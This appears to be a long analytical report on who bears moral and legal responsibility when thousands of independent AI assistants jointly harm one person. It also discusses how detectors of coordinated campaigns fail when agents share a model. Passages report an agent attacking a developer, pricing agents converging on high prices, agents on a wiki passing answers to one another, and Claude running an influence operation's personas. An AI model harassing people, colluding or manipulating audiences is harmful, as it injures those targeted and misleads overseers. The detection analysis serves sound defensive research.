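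Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids this dispute by comparing two lotteries. One picks a setting from 0 to 999 at random, and the other picks from 1 to 1,000. Suppose no single step up makes the victim worse off. Then switching from the first lottery to the second can't make the victim worse off, whatever the result, because it moves each possible result up by just one step. But both lotteries give the same chance of every setting from 1 to 999. They differ only in that the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort where the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible discomfort, so the second is clearly worse for the victim.

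So either some step makes the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even when it is certain to leave the victim no worse off. Either way, a torturer can't prove innocence by saying that one more step makes no difference. Elga's argument is the most secure of these replies because it doesn't depend on finding the harmful step or on any theory of vagueness.

The dispute matters little for the owner's reading time, which is easy to measure, but more for the owner's distress, which may build up without any one message making a noticeable difference. Nefsky's own solution, in *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* argues that people have a reason not to make a harm more secure, even if they don't determine whether it happens. If either view is right, viewers had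 a reason not to write, but it would be unfair to blame them for ignoring a reason they couldn't have known about.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the results. Thompson argued that officials should answer for outcomes they helped to cause, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He opposed both putting all the responsibility on the person at the top and spreading it over the whole organisation.

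According to Thompson, an official who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely can't escape blame by saying that nobody could have predicted this particular one. This matters most for providers. A company with millions of users could predict that many of them would sometimes ask their assistants to contact the same person, even though it couldn't predict that viewers would misidentify this café owner on this day. Viewers had less warning, but those who saw that the video had two million views had some.

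We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because they control it. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that this becomes unfair when a machine learns from experience and nobody can predict how it will behave. It makes little sense to blame the machine either, so nobody would be responsible for some harms.

Daniel Tigard (2021) replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. Holding people responsible can mean blaming them, but it can also mean asking them to explain themselves or put things right. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) challenged believers in the gap to explain more clearly when it arises and why it would be so bad.

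People can also be blamed for knowingly taking a risk, even if they can't predict the specific harm, like someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground without knowing which child it will bite. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, may not have been able to predict the attack, but they knew they had left an agent with an aggressive personality mostly unsupervised. Unpredictability became a much weaker excuse once they let the agent run for another six days.

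The café's assistants behaved much more predictably. Anyone who tells an assistant to "tell them what I think" should expect it to send a civil email or two. The surprise was how many people gave the same instruction. If 4,000 people had each written two emails by hand, the owner would have faced the same backlog and we would have the same trouble assigning blame. The café case is therefore mainly a problem of many hands. AI made this problem much more likely by making messages so easy to send, but it didn't create a new gap in responsibility.

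The responsibility gap becomes more relevant when agents improvise. Suppose an assistant finds the inbox full and contacts the owner's relatives instead. The viewer didn't ask for that and may have had no reason to expect it, so we have to ask what the provider knew about how the assistant tends to behave.

### Blaming the group

If no individual is to blame for the whole harm, perhaps the group is. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them. To be responsible, it must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge its options, and control which one it takes. A company can meet these conditions because its board can receive a report about a flaw, discuss whether to fix it, and order staff to do so.

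The viewers and their assistants can't do any of this together. They have no meeting where they could learn the total and no procedure for deciding to stop. The same is true of other uncoordinated agents, even if they all run on the same model, because agents can act alike without making a decision together. The model's provider may be a group agent, but it is a different group from the one that sent the messages.

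In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held argues that strangers can be responsible as a group. In one case, passengers in a subway carriage watch one man strangle another, although together they could easily stop him. Held argues that they are responsible for failing to act, because any reasonable person could see what to do. In another case, strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to help him while he bleeds to death. The right action isn't obvious here, but Held argues that the strangers are responsible for not organising themselves to choose one.

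Held's passengers can see the victim and one another, but the café's viewers can't see the backlog or the other senders, so it isn't obvious to them that they need to organise. By the time they find out, most of the messages have already arrived.

Held's argument fits the providers better. There are few of them, they know who the others are, and they could agree on how their assistants should treat a person who is suddenly receiving thousands of messages. In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, Kahn gives a related reason for them to act, arguing that people who would otherwise contribute to this kind of harm have a duty to help set up a collective solution. If providers know about the problem and don't try to agree, we could reasonably blame them for not trying, even though none of them sent a message.

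### What each party could know and change

The parties' positions differ considerably:

| Party | What it could know | What it could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User, such as a viewer | That the video was popular, but not how many people were writing | Their own two messages |
| Deployer, such as a phone company that switches on assistants for its customers | How many assistants it has switched on, and their default settings | The settings for all those customers |
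| Provider | How its model usually responds to such a request | The behaviour of every assistant that uses the model |
| Venue, such as the company that runs the café's email | How many messages are reaching one person, while it is happening | When and how the messages arrive, whichever model wrote them |

Each viewer knows their own motive best but has the least power to change the total. A viewer who stays silent saves the owner one minute. If a provider whose model runs half of the assistants changes it so that each sends one message instead of two, the owner receives 2,000 fewer messages and saves nearly 17 hours, which is 1,000 times what one viewer can save.

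This gives the provider a much stronger duty to act, but doesn't by itself make it more blameworthy. Sending two messages is a sensible response to most requests, and the provider might have to monitor private requests to notice that 2,000 customers were complaining about one café. But after several such cases have been in the news, a provider that hasn't even considered a change has a poor excuse.

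The email company can see the total number of messages most directly, but it doesn't know which ones are justified. If it blocks everything after the first 120 messages in an hour, it also blocks customers' bookings and perhaps a warning from someone who knows the real culprit. It has good reason to offer the owner some protection, but less reason to decide alone which complaints the owner sees.

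Users have more responsibility when they can see the effects. After curl's maintainers publicly described their exhaustion, anyone reporting a flaw to them had a reason to check the report carefully first, though not a reason to keep quiet about a real flaw. The reason to check was stronger than any the café's first viewers had, because the maintainers had explained how each report burdened them.

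### Blame, prevention and compensation

A great deal of harm can involve very little blame. If viewers deserve little blame for the 67 hours and providers deserve some, it doesn't follow that the rest of the blame is missing. As Parfit's 1988 draft explains, blame isn't a fixed quantity that people share out. Two murderers who kill someone together don't deserve half the blame each, and 4,000 slightly careless people don't become very guilty because their carelessness happened to fall on one person.

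Someone can have a duty to prevent harm without being to blame for past harm. The duty depends mostly on who can reduce the harm without undue burden, so it falls more heavily on providers and venues than on viewers. Those who fail in this duty may be to blame if the harm happens again, even if nobody was at fault the first time.

People sometimes owe compensation without having done anything wrong. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. Two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. Kutz thinks the friend who fetched the drinks isn't at fault but still owes the gardener some response, such as an apology or help with the cost, because the picnic was a joint project.

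The viewers had no joint project, so Kutz's reason doesn't apply to them. A better reason for providers to contribute is that they profit from making messages so easy to send, while people like the café owner bear some of the loss. It is unfair to leave the whole loss with the owner, who did nothing wrong and had no say in how the assistants worked, though this doesn't settle what the law should require.

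Viewers who accused the wrong person also owe the owner a correction, even if they made an honest mistake. But if all 4,000 asked their assistants to send an apology, the owner would need another 33 hours to read them. It would be better for viewers to correct their public posts, and for whoever posted the video to send a single apology.

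## What the law can and cannot reach

To get compensation, the café owner would need to show that a particular person or company broke a legal rule and that this caused the loss. Many of the relevant rules assume a wrongdoer who intended the harm, agreed to it with others or did a large part of it alone. Those rules fit an organised attack much better than they fit 4,000 strangers using AI assistants.

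### Harassment and threats

In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* bans a "course of conduct" that a person knows, or ought to know, amounts to harassment. If there is one victim, the conduct must occur on at least two occasions. The victim can claim damages for anxiety and financial loss without proving that the harasser intended either.

Each viewer's assistant sent two messages, which may be enough unless a judge treats emails sent minutes apart as one occasion. The claim would probably fail anyway, because English courts require conduct that is "oppressive and unacceptable", as the law firm Humphreys' *Protection from Harassment Act 1997 (PHA)* explains, and two polite complaints fall well short of that. Courts also judge what someone ought to know by what a reasonable person with the same information would think. A viewer who doesn't know about the other 3,999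 has no reason to think that two emails are harassment.

The owner would have a better claim against an organiser. Under the Act, if one person has "aided, abetted, counselled or procured" another's conduct, it counts as the conduct of both. Suppose the person who posted the video included an instruction for viewers to paste into their assistants, and two viewers each used it to send one message. A court could then treat the poster as having acted on two occasions without writing to the café. The owner would have to prove that the poster encouraged the messages and could have foreseen their effect. Posting the video alone probably wouldn't count.

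Flooding an inbox can also be a crime when one person does it. *DPP v Lennon* (2006) concerned a teenager who sent about five million emails to a former employer. England's High Court held that a company with an email address agrees to receive ordinary messages, but not a flood meant to disrupt its system. The café's viewers each sent two ordinary messages to a published address, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

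In the United States, any threats among the 8,000 messages would be the easiest to prosecute, but the sender's state of mind matters more there. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) involved a man prosecuted over messages to a stranger. The trial court had asked only whether a reasonable person would find them threatening, according to a U.S. Courts summary. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove at least recklessness, meaning that the sender knew the messages might seem threatening and sent them anyway.

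If an assistant writes a threat that its user neither asked for nor read, the user may not have been reckless. A user who knew that the assistant had threatened people before would have a much weaker defence.

### Market manipulation

In US law, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it before it traded. Sarao admitted that intent, but Waddell & Reed wanted all its orders to trade, so its part in the 2010 crash could not have been spoofing. US law also generally requires intent or recklessness for other kinds of market manipulation.

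The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. Regulators can act against orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. This rule could apply to trading algorithms that learn to create bubbles, even if nobody told them to. But it wouldn't apply to thousands of agents that sell because they have read the same bad news. Each order accurately reflects its owner's wish to sell, and the regulation doesn't prohibit such orders just because there are too many of them.

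### Price-fixing by shared software

No court appears to have ruled yet on harm from AI agents working for many separate people or organizations. The closest recent judgments concern hotels that used the same pricing software. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing, applies only to agreements, so rivals that separately decide to charge the same high price don't violate it.

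In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), hotel guests in Las Vegas said that room prices rose after several hotels licensed Cendyn's software, which recommended prices. The guests had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and they did not allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that separate licences followed by higher prices were not enough to violate antitrust law. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

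Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City sued over the same software and did better in the Third Circuit, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). They alleged that the hotels continuously sent private data on prices and bookings to the software, which combined it to recommend a price for each hotel. The hotels allegedly followed 90% of the recommendations. In 2022, they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them.

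Those figures alone wouldn't prove an agreement. The court also looked for "plus factors", such as behaviour that would make no sense for a hotel acting alone. A casino hotel normally has a strong reason to cut prices to fill empty rooms, because its guests also gamble. The court thought it plausible that each hotel kept its prices high because it knew the others would too, and allowed the case to continue. The court ruled only on whether the complaint was good enough, so the guests still have to prove what the software did.

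A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* calls the two rulings a split and treats the alleged pooling of confidential data as the important difference. The split may be narrower than it looks, because the Las Vegas guests were no longer arguing that the hotels had agreed with one another.

Two shops whose pricing agents run on the same language model look more like the Las Vegas hotels if each agent sees only its own shop's data and public prices. If the agents settle on high prices by themselves, as some did in laboratory experiments, customers may have no claim under Section 1. The Third Circuit rejected the idea that using identical software is enough, but warned that AI can help rivals coordinate without communicating.

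### Laws aimed at pricing algorithms

California's *AB 325* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. The definition isn't limited to confidential data, so it could include a language model that reads a rival's public prices.

However, using such an algorithm is unlawful only if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if the person using or distributing it coerces someone else into adopting its recommendations. The ban on coercion could apply to a software company that punishes shops for setting their own prices, even if the shops never agreed on anything. It doesn't apply to agents that converge on a high price without pressure from anyone.

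The law also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint needs facts that make an agreement plausible, but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith of the law firm Davis Polk, summarises the main change as the "same prohibited conduct" with a lower pleading standard. This could matter a lot, because customers often can't find out how an algorithm works until a court orders the company to hand over documents. But customers would still have to prove an agreement or coercion to win.

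New York went further for rented homes with a law that took effect in December 2025, becoming the first state to ban landlords from setting rents with pricing algorithms, according to Multifamily Dive, a rental-industry news site. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked a provision that bans following recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution partly protects, but called the decision a "close call".

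New York asked the judge to reconsider, and the software company RealPage opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). If other courts accept the judge's reasoning, states may struggle to ban shared pricing advice without proof of an agreement.

### Causation when many acts add up

Even if the viewers did something unlawful, the owner would have to prove that they caused the loss. Courts usually apply the *but-for test*, under which an act caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. The owner can meet this test for the time spent reading, because without any one viewer the owner would have saved a minute. If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, the 67 hours cost about $2,000, and each viewer caused a loss of 50 cents.

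The but-for test fails when harm begins at a threshold, as when the café's inbox fills up at the 5,000th message and the café then loses $4,800 of bookings. The café would have lost the same bookings if any one of the viewers had been absent, so under the test nobody caused the loss.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a solution in 1985, developing an idea from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under Wright's *NESS test*, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Any 2,500 of the viewers would have sent 5,000 messages, just enough to fill the inbox. Without one of them, the total would be 4,998 and the inbox wouldn't fill. Every viewer belongs to at least one such group, so all 4,000 count as causes.

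The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021). Businesses were insured against losses from diseases that occurred nearby. Insurers argued that no local case of Covid-19 had caused the national lockdown, because the lockdown would have happened without it. The court held that every case was an equally effective cause, and gave the example of 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The court was interpreting insurance contracts, so the judgment doesn't settle how English courts would treat a claim against the viewers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, an act can be a cause even if it is sufficient to produce the harm only in combination with other acts.

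The NESS test would also count a regular customer who sent two emails about a birthday party as a cause of the lost bookings. A court therefore has to separate the angry viewers from the customer by asking who behaved wrongfully. Showing wrongful behavior seems harder for the café owner than getting past the but-for test. A court could find a way round that test, but it would have no reason to do so if sending two civil emails is lawful.

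### Dividing the loss

Courts dealt with harm from many small contributors long before computers. In *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881), a Maryland mill owner sued over slaughterhouse waste in a stream that many others also polluted. The court held that the others' pollution was no defence. It compared the polluters to people who each add a drop of poison to a cup, where one drop may be harmless but fifty may kill.

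The English case *Lambton v Mellish* (1894) concerned two rival refreshment businesses that played organs near the claimant's home. The judge ordered both to stop, and explained that each of two people can be responsible for their combined noise if each knows what the other is doing. Most of the café's viewers did not know what the others were doing. If the owner publicly announced that thousands of messages had arrived, people who kept writing would be in a weaker legal position.

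But these are nuisance cases, and nuisance law protects people's use of land, which an email inbox isn't. US courts have sometimes allowed claims for interference with other kinds of property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a company to stop crawling eBay's website, although its crawler caused at most about 1.5% of the load on the relevant servers. The judge was concerned that other companies would also crawl the site if this one could continue. The owner of a website overloaded by many crawlers could use that argument against each of them.

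The café owner probably couldn't use it in California. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. The state's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails neither damaged its computers nor stopped them working properly. The court did not count the time staff spent reading the emails as harm to the computers, and time spent reading messages is most of the café's problem.

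When several wrongdoers owe money, a court can make each pay only its own share, or it can impose *joint and several liability*, which lets the claimant collect the whole amount from any of them and leaves that one to seek contributions from the rest. Older American pollution cases generally limited each polluter to its own share. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), the Texas Supreme Court allowed joint liability after a lake's owner alleged that salt water from two companies' pipelines had killed the fish. Nobody could divide the loss between the companies, so under the older rule the owner might have recovered nothing.

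*Market-share liability* applies when claimants can't identify who harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or other conditions after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, and few women could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay in proportion to its share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question.

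| Rule | What the café owner might collect | What the owner would have to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each pays its own share | 50 cents from each viewer for reading time | That the viewer acted wrongfully and caused that part of the loss |
| Joint and several liability | $4,800 from any one viewer for the lost bookings | That the viewer acted wrongfully and the loss can't sensibly be divided |
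| Market-share liability | $3,400, half of the total loss, from a provider with half of the market | That the providers' assistants had the same fault and nobody can tell whose assistant sent which message |
| Nuisance | Mainly an order to stop | That the messages interfered with the use of land and the senders knew about one another |

None of these suits the café well. Suing 4,000 people for 50 cents each would cost far more than it recovered, and making one of them pay $4,800 for two polite emails would be grossly unfair. Market-share liability gives more sensible amounts, but courts have rarely extended it beyond DES. It also assumes interchangeable products. If one provider's assistant sends one message and another's sends five, market share is a poor measure of the harm each did.

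The US Supreme Court took a middle course in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Thousands of people had obtained images of a woman's childhood sexual abuse, and she sought her entire loss, about $3.4 million, from one man who possessed two of them. The court rejected that amount, but also refused to let him pay nothing just because she would have suffered without him. It told trial judges to set an amount that reflected the offender's relative role, but gave them no formula. The case shows how a court can divide harm among thousands of strangers. However, it gives the café owner no claim against people who acted lawfully, because all those offenders had committed a serious crime under a law that required compensation.

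### Negligence and objective standards

Someone can be liable for negligence without intending harm. The claimant must usually prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. An ordinary viewer probably acted reasonably, so the owner would do better to sue a provider.

The owner would have to show that the provider could foresee sudden floods of messages and failed to take a reasonable precaution. If a provider with half of the assistants had limited each to one message, the owner would have saved nearly 17 hours, worth $500, so that loss passes the but-for test. The lost bookings fail it because 6,000 messages would still have arrived, and the inbox had room for fewer than 5,000. If every provider had set the same limit, only 4,000 messages would have arrived and the café would have kept its bookings.

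English and American courts also generally don't award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. The owner might therefore prove carelessness and still recover nothing for the bookings. A psychiatric illness caused by the flood would be a stronger basis for a claim, though courts restrict those claims too.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI by objective standards. An AI program may have no intentions, so rules that depend on intent could let people escape liability by handing a task to software. Ayres and Balkin would instead compare the program's behaviour with what the law expects of a reasonable person, or treat the program as intending the foreseeable results of its actions. Because the program itself can't be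 held responsible, the people and companies that design, deploy or use it would be.

This would help when an agent does something that would be wrong if a person did it on purpose. For example, if a trading agent repeatedly placed and cancelled large orders in a way that predictably misled others, its deployer couldn't escape liability simply because nobody had planned it. But the proposal doesn't do much about individually harmless acts that add up to harm, such as the assistant's two emails, which a reasonable person could also have sent. An objective standard is more useful if a court applies it to the provider's decision about how millions of assistants should behave, since the provider can foresee combined effects that a user can't.

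### Product liability in the European Union

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

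So the directive wouldn't compensate the café owner for lost bookings or reading time. It covers lost or corrupted data, but not data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. This exclusion applies to nearly everything in a business inbox. The owner could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness caused by the flood.

The owner would then have to show that an assistant was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A provider could answer that its assistant sent two polite messages, as asked. The owner could reply that a safe assistant should check whether its target is already overwhelmed. Courts must consider how other connected products may foreseeably affect the product, but it is unclear whether this includes thousands of strangers' assistants writing to the same person. If the owner proved a defect, the rest would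 be easier, because companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable under the directive, and a company can't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to a third party's actions.

Not every country will have the new rules in place on time. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A directive binds governments, so someone in Austria generally couldn't enforce it directly against a private company, although Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The new rules apply only to products put on the market after 9 December.

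In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what its AI system did and order the company to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In October 2026, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

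The withdrawn directive would have helped most where nobody could tell why an AI system had acted. The café owner already knows that the assistants sent the messages because their users asked them to. The presumption would have applied only once the owner had shown that a provider was at fault, which is the hardest part of the claim.

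## Telling independent agents from an organised campaign

If someone had organised the messages to the café, the owner would have a much stronger legal claim, and the email company would have a better reason to block the senders. But 8,000 similar emails look much the same whether or not someone organised them. Social platforms have spent years trying to identify organised campaigns, and their methods mostly depend on an assumption about people that may not hold for AI agents.

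### How detectors link accounts

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out a general method for finding coordinated accounts. An analyst chooses a trace that accounts leave, such as the links, images or hashtags they post, or when they post, and records which accounts left which traces. The analyst then connects accounts whose traces are unusually similar and looks for clusters. Popular traces usually count for less because many unconnected accounts leave them, for example by mentioning the same celebrity.

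In one test, Pacheco and colleagues searched tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on one of those days had 404 accounts, which had all posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. The method correctly found that the accounts were connected, but Pacheco and colleagues say it can't show whether anyone meant to deceive. They also warn that the share buttons on news sites can lead strangers to post identical messages.

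*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 125 papers and found little agreement on how closely accounts' actions must match to count as coordinated. Some researchers counted only actions within one second of each other, while others allowed a week. Researchers typically chose similarity thresholds arbitrarily, and the field has no agreed model of how alike unconnected accounts would be by chance. Many studies treat tight timing as a sign of central organisation because human crowds' responses are more spread out in time. That sign is less useful for agents, which can all respond within seconds without an organiser.

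Platforms also disagree about what to look for. In 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa and not show up. Facebook's head of security said the company wouldn't have acted against this under its rule on "coordinated inauthentic behavior", because the teenagers neither used fake accounts nor misled Facebook users. By that standard, 4,000 viewers could post through assistants on their own accounts even if someone had organised them. Facebook has since added rules on coordinated harassment by real users, however.

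### What a match is worth

Pacheco and colleagues assume that authentic users are "somewhat independent of each other" and treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of research on online deception, likewise describes detection as depending centrally on the assumption that legitimate users behave somewhat uniquely.

In an invented example, two accounts in the same campaign match 90% of the time, while two unconnected people match 0.1% of the time. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a match points to a campaign, is 90 divided by 0.1, or 900. If 1% of pairs belong to a campaign, 100,000 pairs include 1,000 campaign pairs, of which 900 match, and 99,000 unconnected pairs, of which 99 match. About 90% of matching pairs therefore belong to a campaign.

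If the unconnected accounts are instead agents running on one model and match 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.8. The same 900 campaign pairs match, but so do 49,500 unconnected pairs, so the probability that a matching pair belongs to a campaign is only about 2%.

A match is much weaker evidence of a campaign even if most accounts still belong to people. If only one unconnected pair in ten consists of agents on the same model, unconnected pairs match about 5% of the time overall, and the probability of a campaign after a match is about 15%.

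Looking for dense clusters doesn't distinguish independent agents from an organised campaign, because unconnected agents on one model would also form a huge, dense cluster. Each of 4,000 such agents would match about 2,000 others, whereas each of 4,000 unconnected people would match about four.

An analyst can't simply multiply the ratios from repeated matches, because two agents that share a model and have similar users will probably match again for the same reason they matched the first time. If each match were independent evidence, twelve in a row, each with a ratio of 1.8, would bring the probability back above 90%.

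The 50% figure is invented, but Anthropic's experiment with 30 agents on one model gives a rough comparison. In that experiment, 18 agents chose the same name for their work, so at least 35% of the pairs of agents matched. Those agents had the same instructions, so agents run by unrelated people would probably match less often. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents can reproduce the patterns of real information campaigns even without direct human control.

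### Measured error rates

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts belong to a campaign, so they have few good measurements of how often detection methods err. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) used ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states. The comparison groups were members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics, and a random set of users. The first three groups often coordinate for legitimate reasons.

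They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of campaign activity that a program catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Their program scored 0.98 on new activity from campaigns it had already seen, but 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns, mainly because it raised more false alarms. A program would score about 0.71 if it caught 90% of campaign activity and about 40% of its alarms were false. The data come from 2018 and 2019, before people had AI assistants that could post for them.

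Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested what happens when a language model writes the innocent posts too. They planted fictional campaigns in data from real channels on Telegram, a messaging platform, and in a simulation of Telegram. One model wrote the posts for 100 of the simulation's 120 innocent channels. They used a detector that compares the meaning of posts, and set it to catch 80% of the campaign's channels. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from their figures.

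| Innocent channels | Campaign | Innocent channels flagged | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | Busy | At most 0.3% | At least 267 |
| Real | Quiet | 16.6% | About 4.8 |
| Simulated, mostly by one model | Busy | 52–60% | 1.3–1.5 |

In the quiet campaign, the detector would catch eight of ten campaign channels but also flag about 32 of 195 innocent ones. In the simulation, a flag was almost useless, much like a match in the invented example. The typical innocent channel in the simulation scored about 40 times as high for similarity as a real innocent channel.

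The simulation probably exaggerates the problem. Its channels shared a model and read much of the same news, whereas a real platform has many models and human writers. The simulated campaign channels also published more ordinary posts, which made them harder to spot. It is still the best available evidence that a detector that works well on people can fail when innocent accounts resemble one another.

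Errors were also more common for some political groups than others. When used to find the quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli channels. A different detector, which compared wording during a crisis, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, but a platform that relied on either detector could punish one political community much more than another.

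Statistical tests can also produce false evidence of coordination. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed logs from a small German wiki that thousands of agents had used as a message board. Murtuza tested whether pairs of edits made close together in time on the same page came from different agents more often than chance would predict. The first result looked highly significant, but the program had selected only pairs by different agents, so all 2,286,667 pairs appeared to support coordination.

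Murtuza's first test would have found coordination in any data, so Murtuza corrected it by selecting pairs without looking at who had made them. Of these pairs, 89% involved different agents, which was less than chance would predict because agents often returned to pages they had already edited. But the agents' messages show that many were passing answers to one another, so the corrected test missed coordination that a person could see by reading the posts.

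### Detecting accounts run by AI

It is hard to pick out the accounts that AI runs and examine only those. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that people recognise AI-written text with 50–52% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and that automated detectors are unreliable on short texts.

A program can do better if it is trained on examples from the model that wrote the posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained one to distinguish between simulated posts and real posts from the same channels. Given one of each, it would rate the simulated post as more likely to be artificial about 96% of the time. A platform usually doesn't know which model wrote a post, so it should expect worse results.

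Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag every viewer's assistant, whether or not anyone had organised the assistants. Li's timing method looks for signs that a person prompted an agent, but it doesn't show whether two agents have the same owner.

Research on Moltbook has therefore looked for signs of shared control. Zhang and colleagues checked agents for duplicate posts, numbered names, activity in the same ten-minute periods as another agent, and replies to their own posts. These signs vary greatly in strength. Strangers' agents can produce identical posts by following the same public instructions, and an agent's replies to itself are no evidence of who owns the others. Only 20 of about 27,000 agents showed at least three of the four signs.

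Li makes a stronger case that one person controlled the four accounts that dominated the site's comments. On 877 occasions, two or more of them commented on the same post, typically 12 seconds apart. It seems unlikely that the same four accounts would coincide on hundreds of posts by chance, especially when nearly all their comments appeared on one day. A 12-second gap on a single post would be weak evidence, because many agents on Moltbook respond within seconds.

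### Evidence that could separate the cases

Better evidence would be something that agents in a campaign share but strangers' agents don't, even if they use the same model.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Privacy cost of disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common owner or payer | Platforms, providers and payment companies | It can attach real names to anonymous accounts |
| Shared instructions | Providers, deployers or users' own devices | It can expose private requests, including ones about health or politics |
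| Activity before any public trigger | The venue | Low, since times and counts may be enough |
| Records of what an agent did | Providers, and companies that host agents | High, since they can reveal a customer's activity across many websites |

Common ownership is the most direct evidence of an organised campaign. If one person owns 500 of the assistants that wrote to the café, those 500 were not acting for independent viewers. But investigators need to check what the accounts share. Assistants running in a provider's data centre may use the same internet addresses even though their users are strangers, and an employer may pay for assistants for thousands of staff who each give their own instructions.

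Shared instructions suggest a common source if the wording is unusual. If 3,000 viewers pasted the same 200-word request into their assistants, someone must have written it, although that person may have posted it for others to use without directing anyone further. If the viewers typed 3,000 different requests, the emails were probably similar because of the shared model and video. A provider could report how many requests were nearly identical without revealing what they said.

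Timing can rule out a public trigger. If 300 complaints reached the café before anyone posted the video publicly, the post didn't prompt them. The senders might have seen the video in a private group chat, so this wouldn't prove that someone organised them, but it would give investigators a good reason to look for an organiser. A lack of early complaints proves much less, because an organiser can wait for a real event.

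AI providers' records can connect accounts that seem unrelated in a platform's own data. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned an operation that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media. Claude also decided when the accounts should comment on or like other people's posts. Anthropic could see the operator's instructions, which were not visible to the platforms because each could see only its own accounts.

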